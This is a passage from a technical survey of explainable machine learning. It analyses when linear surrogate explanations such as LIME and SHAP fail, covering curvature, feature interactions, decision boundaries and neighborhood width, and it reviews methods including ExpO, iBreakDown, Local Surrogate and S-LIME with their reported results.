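| Low-curvature design | 70 | 77.3% |
| Low-curvature design plus gradient penalty | 25 | 77.3% |
| Adversarial training | 64 | 77.0% |

At a ratio of 271, the formula gives an R² above 0.9 only if σ is below about 0.002 in the network's input units. At a ratio of 25, the limit is about 0.02. These figures are rough because they treat the loss as quadratic. The standard network used a smooth approximation of ReLU whose curvature is concentrated in narrow bends, so the Hessian at one point may not reflect the curvature of a wider neighborhood. The comparison between training methods is more reliable, and it shows that most of the curvature was unnecessary for accuracy. The low-curvature design took about 1.6 times as long to train as the standard network, and adversarial training, which uses images altered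 to fool the network, took about five times as long.

Later work supports the view that curvature depends heavily on training. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) changed only the learning rate, which is the size of each training step. They scored how far a small, deliberately chosen perturbation can turn the gradient, on a scale from 0 to about 2. For a 50-layer network that classifies photographs, a learning rate near the largest that training tolerates cut the score from 0.61 to 0.10 and raised accuracy from 77 to 83 percent. An explicit penalty achieved 0.11 and 84 percent but took about four times as long. Mehrpanah and colleagues also prove, under idealized assumptions, that larger learning rates lower curvature. Their experiments trained networks from scratch on a small dataset, so the effect on large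 pretrained models is unknown.

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the curvature of the surfaces where an image classifier's label changes. This curvature is again a Hessian divided by a slope, restricted to directions along the surface. Training method affected the curvature much more than architecture or accuracy did, and adversarial training made the surfaces flatter. At every boundary point they examined, the surface curved toward the image in some directions and away from it in others, so offsets can cancel.

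Paiton and colleagues also found much less curvature in randomly chosen directions than in the directions where the boundary is closest. Random perturbations mostly sample the flatter directions, so a surrogate could fit those samples well and still be wrong about the few directions in which a small change would alter the label.

All of these measurements concern small changes to pixels, so they do not apply directly to LIME, which masks patches. There, the obstacle to a linear fit is interaction between patches rather than curvature.

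### Training the model so that a line fits

If developers can reduce a model's curvature during training without losing much accuracy, they can make the model easier to explain. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb, Perer and colleagues, 2019) proposes a method for this called ExpO. It fits a linear surrogate around each training input, much as LIME does, and adds the surrogate's mean squared error, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the training loss as a penalty.

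Training then adjusts the model to reduce both its prediction errors and the surrogate's error. For a quadratic f, the surrogate's error is the ½σ⁴‖H‖² derived above, so the method penalizes curvature over a neighborhood whose size can be chosen. The fit needs at least as many perturbations as features, and its computation grows with the cube of the number of features. A version that needs less computation perturbs one random feature at a time. It generally improved fidelity less, and it would not penalize x₁x₂ at all, because that function is linear in each feature when the other is held fixed.

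Plumb and colleagues tested ExpO on seven regression datasets, with features and targets scaled to a variance of 1. They explained the trained models with LIME and measured its mean squared error on perturbations with a standard deviation of 0.1. The table omits one dataset, in which the target is almost linear in the features and all errors were tiny.

| Dataset | LIME error, normal model | LIME error, ExpO | Test error, normal model | Test error, ExpO |
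|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car mileage | 0.041 | 0.011 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Communities | 0.110 | 0.079 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Housing | 0.140 | 0.057 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Music | 0.112 | 0.066 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Red wine quality | 0.033 | 0.0025 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Song release year | 0.117 | 0.029 | 0.583 | 0.557 |

LIME's error fell by 28 to 92 percent, while prediction errors stayed about the same or fell slightly. For a model that predicts deaths in hospital, the surrogate's error fell from 0.182 to 0.051, and accuracy was 83.4 percent, compared with 83.0 percent under normal training. Ordinary penalties on the size of a network's weights had little effect on fidelity, so the gain did not come from simplifying the network overall.

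LIME's error at the input was almost as large as its average error over the neighborhood, so most of the error was an offset rather than a wrong slope. This is the result to expect from step 2 of the derivation when LIME fits its line over a much wider neighborhood than the one used for scoring.

Plumb and colleagues also tested whether better fidelity helps people. Participants tried to raise a model's predicted house price by changing one feature at a time, guided by LIME's weights. The 54 whose data the researchers kept needed an average of 8.0 steps with the ExpO model and 11.45 with the normal one. Of these participants, 28 found the ExpO model's explanations more useful, 11 found the normal model's more useful, and 15 were undecided. This is some of the best evidence that fidelity matters in practice, since the task depends on how the model responds to changes.

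More recent work builds the surrogate into the model. An interpretable mesomorphic network uses a neural network to produce a set of linear weights for each input, and its prediction is the weighted sum of that input's features plus a constant. The linear formula therefore matches the prediction exactly, but its weights can still be wrong. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) gives the example y = x₁ + 3x₂ at the input (2, 4). Weights of 7 and 0 give the correct output of 14, although the true slopes are 1 and 3.

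*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) reproduces the outputs of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 almost perfectly with a matrix computed for one input. The ordinary matrix of slopes does not reproduce them. The paper's matrix treats parts of the model's computation as constants, so it may not predict what the model does when the input changes.

Hammer and colleagues correct the weights with a penalty much like ExpO's. They take the weights for one training example, use them to predict the network's output at points between that example and similar ones, and penalize the squared error. Their first test used the function 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, the product x₁x₂ with both features shifted by one. At the input they examined, the true slopes are 0.67 and 0.90. The network trained without the penalty gave weights of about −0.005 and 0.009, and the one trained with it gave 0.66 and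 0.91. The two networks had almost the same prediction error, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

But correct slopes do not remove the curvature, so by the R² formula even the true slopes at that input would have an R² of only 0.56 at σ = 1. The penalty can reduce curvature further only by moving the model away from the function it is supposed to learn. On seven real datasets, the penalty raised average AUROC (a measure of how well a classifier ranks cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) from 0.808 to 0.818. But AUROC fell on two datasets, and on one with 1,636 features it dropped from 0.787 to 0.752 because the tuning procedure chose too strong a penalty.

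Both methods also require control over training. An outside auditor who can only query a lender's finished model cannot change its curvature.

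## What additive weights leave out when features interact

For a surrogate fitted to masks, the obstacle is interaction, where the effect of one part depends on whether another part is present. With the rest of the input held fixed, the interaction between parts i and j is

f(both) − f(only i) − f(only j) + f(neither)

A spam filter that returns 1 for a comment containing both "free" and "prize", and 0 otherwise, has an interaction of 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 between the two words. For the filter described earlier, which flags a comment with either word, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. A model is additive over masks exactly when the interaction is zero for every pair of parts, whichever other parts are present.

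### Splitting a model by the number of parts involved

Let zⱼ be 1 if a mask keeps part j and 0 if it removes it, and let sⱼ = 2zⱼ − 1, which is +1 or −1. Any function of n on/off parts is then a weighted sum of products:

f = c₀ + Σ cⱼsⱼ + Σ cⱼₖsⱼsₖ + (products of three or more)

The factor (1 + sⱼ)/2 equals 1 when part j is kept and 0 when it is removed, while (1 − sⱼ)/2 does the reverse. Multiplying together one of these factors for each part gives a function that equals 1 at a single mask and 0 at all others. We get the formula above by weighting each of these functions by f's output at its mask, adding them up and multiplying out the brackets.

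The YouTube comment with seven tokens has 128 masks, so its formula has 128 coefficients: one constant, 7 for single tokens, 21 for pairs, and 99 for groups of three or more. A linear surrogate can include only the constant and the seven single-token coefficients. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the same split, called a Fourier transform, to search for interactions in the inputs of language models.

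Suppose now that the masks are uniformly random, so that each part has an even chance of staying, independently of the rest. Every product of sⱼ's then averages zero, and no two different products are correlated. A least-squares linear fit therefore keeps c₀ and the single coefficients cⱼ unchanged and drops everything else. Its R² is the single coefficients' share of the total:

R² = Σ cⱼ² / (sum of all squared coefficients except c₀²)

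The weight a user sees for part j is 2cⱼ, which equals f's average output over the masks that keep the part minus its average output over the masks that remove it. An interaction can shift these averages, so it may affect the weights even though the surrogate has no term for it.

### Four filters and their weights

Here are four possible filters for a comment that contains both "free" and "prize", each with its best linear fit under uniformly random masks.

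| | Both needed | Either suffices | Half a point each | Exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output with neither word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output with one word | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Output with both words | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Weight of each word | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Constant | −¼ | ¼ | 0 | ½ |
| R² | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 |

For the first filter, a logical AND, the surrogate is −¼ + ½z₁ + ½z₂. It returns ¾ when both words are present, ¼ when only one is, and −¼ when neither is. It is off by ¼ in every case, so its mean squared error is 1/16. The variance of f is 3/16, which gives an R² of 2/3.

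The first three filters have identical weights, but deleting "free" lowers the score by 1 under the first, by 0 under the second and by ½ under the third. Someone using the weights to get the comment past the filter would expect a drop of ½ in every case. Shapley values do not distinguish these filters either, because they divide a total of 1 between two interchangeable words, giving each word ½ in all three cases.

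The last filter, exclusive-or, is the extreme case. Each word raises the score when the other is absent and lowers it by the same amount when the other is present. These effects cancel, so both weights are zero and the surrogate is the constant ½. Exclusive-or is the on/off counterpart of x₁x₂ at (0, 0), where both linear weights are also zero.

With more than two features, AND gets worse quickly. An AND of d features is the product of d factors (1 + sⱼ)/2. Multiplied out, it has 2ᵈ terms with the same coefficient, 1/2ᵈ. Of the 2ᵈ − 1 terms that are not constant, d involve a single feature, so

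R² = d / (2ᵈ − 1)

and each weight is 1/2ᵈ⁻¹. At three features R² is 0.43, and at five it is 0.16. With all five features present, f returns 1 and the surrogate 0.19. RMSE would hide the deterioration, since it falls from 0.25 for two features to 0.16 for five. A five-way AND is almost always 0 under random masks, and a surrogate that stays near 0 is rarely far off.

### The masks that LIME draws

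LIME's image version keeps each superpixel with probability ½, although its kernel then gives more weight to masks that remove fewer superpixels. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) derives the weights for a simple shape detector, which returns 1 if every pixel of a chosen shape is bright enough and 0 otherwise. If the whole shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a weight of 1 and all others get 0. If the shape spreads over p superpixels, each of them gets about 1/2ᵖ⁻¹ when the kernel is wide. Five runs on a handwritten digit, with 1,000 perturbations each, matched the theory.

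Garreau and Mardaoui regard this as reassuring, since only the relevant superpixels get any weight. The weights do locate the shape, but the weights also depend on where the segmentation cuts the image. The same detector can have one weight of 1 and a perfect fit if the shape lies within one superpixel, or two weights of ½ and an R² of about 2/3 if it spans two. Garreau and Mardaoui note that the halving occurs even if only a sliver of the shape crosses into the second superpixel. Merging the two superpixels would remove the interaction without changing the model.

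For text, LIME makes every number of removed words equally likely. All five words of an AND therefore remain together in about one mask in six, compared with one in 32 if each word independently had an even chance of being removed. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) derived the weights for this scheme in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*. For a long text and a very wide kernel, their formulas give each word in an AND of d words a weight of about 6/((d + 1)(d + 2)), and a least-squares calculation for the same masks gives an R² of 3/(d + 2).

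| Features in the AND | Weight, uniform masks | R², uniform masks | Weight, text masks | R², text masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.43 |

The two R² columns differ only because they use different masks. Changing the masks does not improve R² for exclusive-or, and both of its weights remain zero.

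Up to sampling noise, LIME's weights for a sum of models are the sum of its weights for each model, so these simple cases can be combined. Mardaoui and Garreau explain a small decision tree that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". The tree can be written as z₁ + z₂z₃ − z₁z₂z₃, where each z is 1 if the corresponding word is present and 0 otherwise. Under uniform masks, the two-word AND adds ½ to each of its words, and the three-word AND subtracts ¼ from each of its words. "Food" therefore gets a weight of 0.75, and the other two words get 0.25 each. In 100 runs of LIME's default text version on a Yelp review, the same three words stood out and all others had weights near zero.

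Mardaoui and Garreau conclude that LIME gives meaningful explanations for such trees. The weights identify the right words and rank "food" first. But they also wrongly imply that deleting "everything" from a review that contains all three words would lower its score. The score would stay the same because "food" alone keeps the output at 1.

### "Never fails to impress"

Such combinations are common in ordinary language. Kang and colleagues use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", which a sentiment classifier rates as positive. Masking "never" turns the rating negative. Methods that assign one number to each word give positive weights to both "never" and "fails", so a reader could conclude that the model treats "fails" as praise, when it is responding to the pair. If the model handled the double negative perfectly, its rating would be positive with both words or neither, and negative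 with either alone. This pattern is the negation of exclusive-or, and under uniform masks both words would have a weight of zero.

There is some reason to expect features to interact in language models generally, since most are transformers, which process each word in the context of the others. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024) argues from theory that transformers struggle to represent additive functions, and tests the claim on synthetic data in which each feature added a fixed amount to the log odds of a label. Small fully connected networks learned the relationship with some error, but common transformer models returned almost the same output whatever the input. The paper infers that a surrogate will probably have low fidelity if the model itself can hardly represent it.

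That inference is plausible but does not strictly follow, since a model can be far from additive overall and still be close to additive over the masks of one sentence. Kang and colleagues also cite evidence that the large coefficients of deep networks are few and mostly involve small groups of features, usually fewer than five. This makes interactions easier to find but does little to help a linear surrogate, which already fails to explain a third of the variance on a two-way AND.

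### A two-year-old on the Titanic

With tabular data, the same problem can make explanation methods contradict one another. Gosiewska and Biecek (2019), in *iBreakDown*, trained a random forest to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic, then used several methods to explain its prediction that a two-year-old boy in second class had a 0.964 chance of survival.

Besides LIME and SHAP, the paper uses Break Down with two feature orders. Break Down sets one feature after another to the passenger's value across the whole dataset and records how much the average prediction changes at each step.

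| Feature | Break Down, class before age | Break Down, age before class | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (two) | +0.81 | +0.27 | +0.41 | −0.16 |
| Class (second) | −0.06 | +0.48 | +0.24 | −0.03 |
| Sex (male) | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.09 | +0.41 |

(The paper prints −0.66 for class when class comes before age. This is almost certainly a misprint for −0.06, because age and class should together contribute 0.75 in either order.)

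The methods disagree on the sign of every feature's weight. For example, being in second class counts slightly against the boy or strongly for him, depending on the method.

Much of the disagreement comes from the historical record. A textbook chapter on the method, *Break-down Plots for Interactions (iBreak-down Plots)*, gives the survival counts for males and defines boys as those aged 16 or under.

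| | Boys | Men | All males |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second class | 11 of 12 (91.7%) | 13 of 166 (7.8%) | 13.5% |
| All others | 22 of 69 (31.9%) | 306 of 1,469 (20.8%) | 21.3% |
| Total | 40.7% | 19.5% | 20.5% |

The overall rate is 20.5 percent. If we consider class first, second class lowers the rate by 7 points, to 13.5 percent, and being a boy then raises it by 78 points. If we consider age first, being a boy raises the rate by 20 points, to 40.7 percent, and second class then raises it by another 51. Adding the two first steps, −7 and +20, to the overall rate predicts 33.7 percent for a boy in second class. The actual rate is 91.7 percent, and the 58-point difference is the interaction. The 91.7 percent rate is based on only 12 boys, but the contrast with second-class men is unlikely to be due to chance.

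The forest learned something similar. Age contributes 0.81 when it is added after class and 0.27 when it is added before, a difference of 0.54, and the difference for class is the same. Break Down assigns the whole 0.54 to whichever feature comes second. Splitting it evenly would give contributions of 0.54 for age and 0.21 for class. SHAP gives 0.41 for age and 0.24 for class because it averages over the orders of all the features, including features that interact with both age and class or with neither.

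An interaction between age and class does not explain why LIME's weight for being male adds 0.41 to a boy's chances, while the other methods' weights lower them. LIME's bins may be part of the reason, because they group a two-year-old with the rest of the youngest quarter of passengers, including young adults. Garreau and von Luxburg also show that tabular LIME produces potentially misleading artifacts on models built from partitions, such as random forests. Gosiewska and Biecek advise against relying on any of the three methods here, because none of them includes interactions.

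### iBreakDown and its benchmark

Their alternative, iBreakDown, lets a pair of features share one entry in the explanation. It works in four steps.

1. For each feature, set it to the passenger's value in every row of the data and record the change in the average prediction.
2. Do the same for each pair of features, and subtract the two separate changes. The remainder is the pair's interaction.
3. Rank all single effects and interactions by absolute size. Go down the list and accept each feature or pair whose members are still unused.
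4. Fix the accepted features and pairs in that order, and report how far the average prediction moves each time.

For the two-year-old, the interaction of 0.54 is larger than either separate effect, so under these rules age and class would appear together with a contribution of 0.75. The user no longer has to choose between two explanations of the effect of second class. But the single number combines the main effects with the interaction, and Gosiewska and Biecek leave separating them for future work.

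Interactions can also be negative. The chapter explains the prediction for an eight-year-old boy in first class with a fare of 72. First class alone raises the average prediction by 0.185 and the fare alone by 0.143, but together they raise it by only 0.098. A fare of 72 is high for the ship but low for first class, so the combination indicates a cheap first-class ticket.

In the same example, iBreakDown cannot show that age interacts with fare (−0.164) and with class (−0.100), because it uses each feature only once and age comes first on its own. The contribution of the fare–class pair therefore still depends on the feature order, and drops from 0.098 on its own to 0.039 after age.

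To find out how common interactions are, Gosiewska and Biecek trained four models on each of 28 public datasets with yes-or-no labels, then explained 50 predictions from each trained model, 5,600 in all. One model was a random forest, and the other three were gradient boosting machines, which add up many small decision trees. The trees had depth 1 in the first of these machines, 2 in the second and 3 in the third. A tree of depth 1 uses only one feature, so a sum of such trees has no interactions.

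The paper concludes that a majority of the explanations contained interactions, but its own tables add up to only 36 percent.

| Model | Explanations with an interaction | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Boosting, depth 1 (additive) | 205 of 1,400 | 15% |
| Boosting, depth 2 | 466 of 1,400 | 33% |
| Boosting, depth 3 | 650 of 1,400 | 46% |
| Random forest | 715 of 1,400 | 51% |
| All models | 2,036 of 5,600 | 36% |

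As expected, the rows show more interactions in models that can represent more of them. Only the random forest exceeds half, and only narrowly.

The 205 cases in the additive models are a reason for caution about the method. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute them to correlations in the data, but that explanation does not fit the procedure, because step 1 overwrites a feature in every row regardless of the other values. The package's source code, *Model Agnostic Sequential Variable Attributions with Interactions*, shows that the software does this. If f is a sum of separate effects, overwriting two features changes the average by the sum of the changes from overwriting each one alone, however strongly the features are correlated.

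A likelier cause is the scale of the output. Boosting machines for yes-or-no labels normally add up log odds, and converting these into probabilities creates interactions as well as curvature. Suppose the log odds are −4 and each of two features adds 2. The probability is 0.02 with neither feature, 0.12 with one and 0.50 with both, so each separate effect is 0.10 and the interaction is 0.28. If the benchmark used probabilities, as the Titanic example does, iBreakDown could flag such a pair even in a model whose log odds are additive.

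Scale does not easily explain all the cases. In three datasets, all 50 explanations were flagged, which accounts for 150 of the 205 cases. On one of these datasets, every explanation of the additive model contains four or more interactions, while none of the 50 explanations of the depth-2 model contains any. This looks more like a fault in the ranking than a property of the models.

The ranking also does not test for statistical significance, and according to the chapter, it can go wrong in small samples. A software setting multiplies the size of every interaction before ranking, so a user can make pairs appear more often without changing the model. The 36 percent therefore measures how often an interaction outranked the single effects under one setting. It includes some false alarms and misses any interaction whose features had already been used.

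## How nearby decision boundaries and neighborhood size change the result

If a classifier returns only labels, its output is constant except for jumps at its decision boundaries. The slope of a linear surrogate then depends entirely on which boundaries the perturbations cross, and therefore on the width of the neighborhood. Classifiers that return probabilities behave much the same if the probability rises from near 0 to near 1 over a distance much shorter than that width.

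### A classifier with two boundaries

Let f(x) be 1 if |x| exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise, like an alarm that goes off when a reading is unusually high or low. The boundaries are at −1 and 1.

At x = 0, every symmetric neighborhood gives a slope of zero, because f returns the same output at x and −x. A user would conclude that the feature doesn't matter, even though a move of slightly more than 1 in either direction flips the label. Label agreement would not expose the problem. If the perturbations are normally distributed with standard deviation σ = 0.5, a constant surrogate agrees with f on about 95 percent of them. R², by contrast, is 0 for every neighborhood wide enough to reach the boundaries.

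At x = 0.9, one boundary is 0.1 away and the other 1.9 away. The fitted slope under bell-curve noise is the average of f's gradients, as noted earlier, and for a jump this average equals the density of perturbations at the boundary. The jump at −1 counts negatively because f falls there as x increases:

slope = [φ((1 − x)/σ) − φ((1 + x)/σ)] / σ

Here φ is the standard bell curve. The last column of the table shows where the surrogate crosses 0.5 and its predicted label changes.

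| σ | Perturbations above 1 | Perturbations below −1 | Slope | R² | Surrogate's boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0% | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | none nearby |
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 2.42 | 0.44 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 0% | 0.78 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 48% | 17% | 0.07 | 0.09 | −1.19 |

At σ = 0.02, fewer than one perturbation in three million crosses a boundary, so the surrogate is a constant. At σ = 0.5, the surrogate's boundary almost exactly matches the nearer boundary of f. At σ = 2, the two boundaries have opposite effects on the slope, and these nearly cancel. The surrogate then returns 0.65 at the input, which f labels 0, and implies a label of 0 only for points to the left of −1.19.

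When a linear surrogate is fitted to labels that jump once, and the noise is Gaussian, its R² cannot exceed 2/π, or about 0.64, because a straight line cannot fit a step exactly. A surrogate can therefore have an R² of 0.6 and still locate the boundary correctly.

### LIME and the nearest boundary

In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) found that LIME often behaves like the σ = 2 surrogate. They defined local fidelity as the surrogate's accuracy on points drawn uniformly from a ball around the input. The ball's radius is a percentage of the distance from the input to the farthest data point. The ball doesn't depend on the surrogate, so different surrogates can be compared on the same points.

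Their main example is the half-moons dataset, two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. They trained a random forest on it and plotted the line where LIME's surrogate crosses 0.5 for three inputs in different places. The three lines had similar slopes, although the nearest stretch of the forest's boundary ran in a different direction for each input. In one case, LIME's line sloped upward where the nearest boundary sloped downward. Fidelity was also clearly worse in small balls than in large ones, the opposite of what a local explanation should achieve.

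Laugel and colleagues blame LIME's near-global sampling, which lets features that matter across the dataset hide those that matter only near the input. In a decision tree, for example, splits near the root affect almost every prediction, while those near the leaves affect only a few.

Their remedy, Local Surrogate, has three steps:

1. Search outward from the input, in a growing ball, for the closest point that f labels differently.
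2. Draw new perturbations uniformly from a ball around that point.
3. Fit the linear surrogate to f's labels for them.

The comparison below uses random forests, a test radius of 5 percent, and AUROC as the score. "Narrower kernel" means LIME with a reduced kernel width chosen for each dataset.

| Dataset | LIME | LIME, narrower kernel | Local Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
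| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

On the half-moons dataset, narrowing the kernel helps nearly as much as moving the sampling to the boundary. This weakens the paper's argument that the problem is more than a badly set parameter, at least for the paper's own illustration. The four real datasets support the argument much better, since a narrower kernel gained at most 0.03, while Local Surrogate gained 0.10 to 0.18 over standard LIME.

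AUROC is a lenient score, however, because it measures only how well the surrogate ranks points. Within 0.5 of x = 0.9, the σ = 2 surrogate from the example has a perfect AUROC because both it and f increase with x, yet it gives the input the wrong label. AUROC is also undefined when the ball contains only one label. Laugel and colleagues warn that a radius can be too small to reach the boundary.

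Local Surrogate also changes what the weights mean. They describe the nearest boundary, which may be far from the input, so they show what would flip the label rather than how the output responds to small changes around the input. In a later thesis, Laugel (2020) made this explicit by defining the locality of an explanation as the part of the decision boundary that it approximates.

That definition works well at x = 0.9, where sampling within 0.3 of the boundary at 1 gives a slope of 2.5, which has the correct sign. At x = 0, the two boundaries are equally close, so the search finds one of them first at random, and the slope is either 2.5 or −2.5. Each slope is accurate for its own boundary, but a user who sees only one will believe that the label can change only if x moves in that direction.

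*ABLE* extends the idea of sampling at the boundary. It draws points near the input and runs an adversarial attack on each, searching for the smallest change that flips the label. A second attack starts from the flipped point and restores the original label. The two resulting points lie on opposite sides of the boundary, and *ABLE* fits a logistic regression to many such pairs as the surrogate.

Across six datasets and three types of neural network, the average R² of ABLE's four variants ranged from 0.83 to 0.91, compared with 0.50 for LIME. But each method's R² was measured on its own kind of neighborhood. ABLE's test points were within 0.2 of the input, in features scaled to a variance of 1, while LIME's perturbations would typically be five or more units away on the credit data, which has 23 features. A smaller neighborhood is usually easier to fit, so ABLE's higher R² could reflect the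 easier test, the bracketing of the decision boundary, or both. Three of the four variants also need the black box's gradients, and the one that uses only queries had the lowest average, 0.83.

### Why a very narrow kernel gives empty explanations

Gaudel and colleagues show why reducing LIME's kernel width eventually stops working as a fix for a neighborhood that is too wide. They used LIME, with its quartile bins switched off, to explain a random forest's predictions on a wine dataset. For one wine, a kernel width of 0.1 gave every feature a weight of zero, and raising the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking of the features.

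The zeros arise because LIME samples its perturbations without regard to the kernel width. Reducing the width lowers their weights without moving them closer to the input. At σ = 0.1, a perturbation at distance 1 has a weight of e⁻¹⁰⁰, so the input is effectively the only data point left, and a constant fits one point perfectly. The ridge penalty, which has little effect when thousands of perturbations carry weight, then pushes the slopes to zero. With masks, drawing more perturbations doesn't help, because even the closest one removes a whole word or patch.

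Their fix, S-LIME (smoothed LIME), draws perturbations from a distribution that narrows as σ shrinks, and weights them equally. For tabular data, it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. For images, it replaces the mask's zeros and ones with numbers between 1 − σ and 1, so a patch with value 0.8 is 80 percent original and 20 percent black. As σ approaches zero, the surrogate's weights converge to f's gradient with respect to these numbers instead of disappearing. The method does not work for text because a word cannot be partly present.

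Gaudel and colleagues compared the two methods on images, time series and tables, choosing the σ with the best average R² for each. These are some of their results:

| Black box | Data | R², LIME | R², S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (image network) | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| VGG16 (image network) | Handwritten digits | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| ResNet (deep network) | FordA time series | 0.10 | 0.73 |
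| Small neural network | COMPAS | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Logistic regression | COMPAS | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Decision tree | COMPAS | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Random forest | COMPAS | 0.30 | 0.30 |

As with ABLE, part of the gain in R² may come from scoring over smaller neighborhoods. Recall is stronger evidence because it does not depend on a scoring neighborhood. It rose from 0.52 with LIME to 1.00 with S-LIME for the logistic regression on COMPAS, but only from 0.65 to 0.66 for the decision tree.

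Trees and forests gain so little because they are piecewise constant, like the classifier with two boundaries. Their gradient is zero almost everywhere, so S-LIME with a narrow neighborhood correctly returns zeros, which don't show what affects the decision. Gaudel and colleagues suggest a wider neighborhood or a rule-based surrogate for such models.

No single width suits every input. For three inputs to the same ResNet, R² was highest at widths of 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02, a 200-fold range. For a simple logistic regression, the same width was best for all three. In the time-series experiments, the width with the highest R² also produced the explanations that best covered the truly important segments, so R² is a reasonable guide when the important features are unknown. It can't be used to choose a width at x = 0 in the two-boundary example, because no width there has an R² above 0.

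*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) makes neighborhood size an explicit setting for models with yes-or-no features. Each feature flips independently with probability 1/(1 + eᶜ), where c is a concentration parameter. The paper writes c as σ, but unlike a larger kernel width, a larger c makes the neighborhood smaller. With 20 features, an average of 10 flip at c = 0 and about one at c = 3.

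They also require the surrogate to match f exactly at the input, which they found LIME systematically fails to do. With that requirement, they can bound what they call relevance error. Take all the perturbations to which the surrogate gives the same output as it gives the input. Relevance error is the average squared difference, divided by 4, between f's outputs for those perturbations and f's output for the input. It is at most

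(1 + e⁻ᶜ)ᴷ × the surrogate's fidelity error

where fidelity error is the average squared gap between f and g over the whole neighborhood, also divided by 4. The multiplier comes from a simple count. A perturbation that leaves the K selected features unchanged always gets the same surrogate output as the input, and this happens with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶜ)ᴷ. Errors in a group that makes up at least this share of the neighborhood cannot average more than the overall error divided by the share. For K = 5, the multiplier is 32 at c = 0 and about 1.3 at c = 3.

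The guarantee therefore becomes tighter as the neighborhood shrinks, but part of the improvement does not reflect a better surrogate. At c = 5 with 20 features, 87 percent of the perturbations are unchanged copies of the input, so almost any surrogate that matches f there will have a small error. Koriche and colleagues varied K, c and the number of perturbations, and both of their proposed algorithms had consistently lower relevance error than LIME. LIME sometimes had lower fidelity error because its surrogate does not have to match f at the input.

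### No surrogate fits every neighborhood

Han and colleagues describe all such methods as local function approximation. An explanation is the surrogate with the smallest average loss over a neighborhood:

g* = argmin over g in G of E[ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)], with ξ drawn from Z

G is the family of surrogates, Z is the distribution of the random change ξ, and ℓ is a loss whose average is zero only if g matches f throughout the neighborhood. Han and colleagues prove that eight methods fit this description, including LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion and plain gradients. The methods differ only in Z and in the loss. Two of them can therefore explain the same prediction differently without either being wrong, just as the slopes 2.42, 0.78 and 0.07 at x = 0.9 are each the best for a different neighborhood width.

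Under the "no free lunch" theorem described earlier, every explanation has some neighborhood of the same input where its worst loss is at least

d(f, G) = min over g in G of max over all inputs of the loss

This is the largest error of the best surrogate. In the proof, the neighborhood is the straight line from x to the input in the domain where g* has its largest loss.

In the two-boundary example, d is 0.5 if the loss is absolute error, because any line has an error of at least 0.5 on one side of a jump from 0 to 1, and the constant 0.5 has an error of exactly 0.5 everywhere. The σ = 0.02 surrogate is practically the constant 0, so its error is about 1 at every point beyond a boundary.

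The theorem rules out a linear explanation that is more accurate than d on every neighborhood, but d can be tiny. If f never departs from some straight line by more than 0.01, the theorem is compatible with an explanation that is accurate to within 0.01 for every input. How far f lies from the linear family therefore matters much more than whether it lies outside it.

The theorem also does not identify where an explanation starts to fail. The constant 0 fails 0.1 away from x = 0.9 but 1 unit away from x = 0, and a user would want to know the difference. The guaranteed failure may also occur at only one point on the line, with a small average error over the rest. The proof does not use the assumption that g* fits its own neighborhood well, so the result also applies to surrogates that fit nowhere.

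Han and colleagues read the theorem as showing that no method can be best across all neighborhoods, but it applies only to a single fixed explanation, not to a method that refits its surrogate for each neighborhood. Their experiments give more direct evidence about methods. They explained 100 predictions of a neural network that estimates life expectancy from national statistics, then altered the features that each method had ranked as least important. The prediction should change less when the ranking is better. When they replaced features with zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion were among the best methods. When they added small random noise instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did best. They found the same pattern on a dataset of home-equity loans. As with infidelity, the choice of perturbations partly determined which method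 did best.

### Checking whether one boundary is enough

Some inputs have no satisfactory linear explanation at any width, and a user would benefit from a warning. In *When Should We Use Linear Explanations?*, Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët (2022) propose APE (Adapted Post-hoc Explanations), a method that examines the decision boundary before choosing the type of explanation. They want explanations to be unambiguous as well as faithful, and the two opposite slopes at x = 0 would be ambiguous.

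APE works as follows:

1. It finds the closest input with a different label, as Local Surrogate does.
2. It samples a region around that point large enough to include the original input.
3. It divides the samples by whether they share the original input's label, and tests whether each group forms a single cluster.
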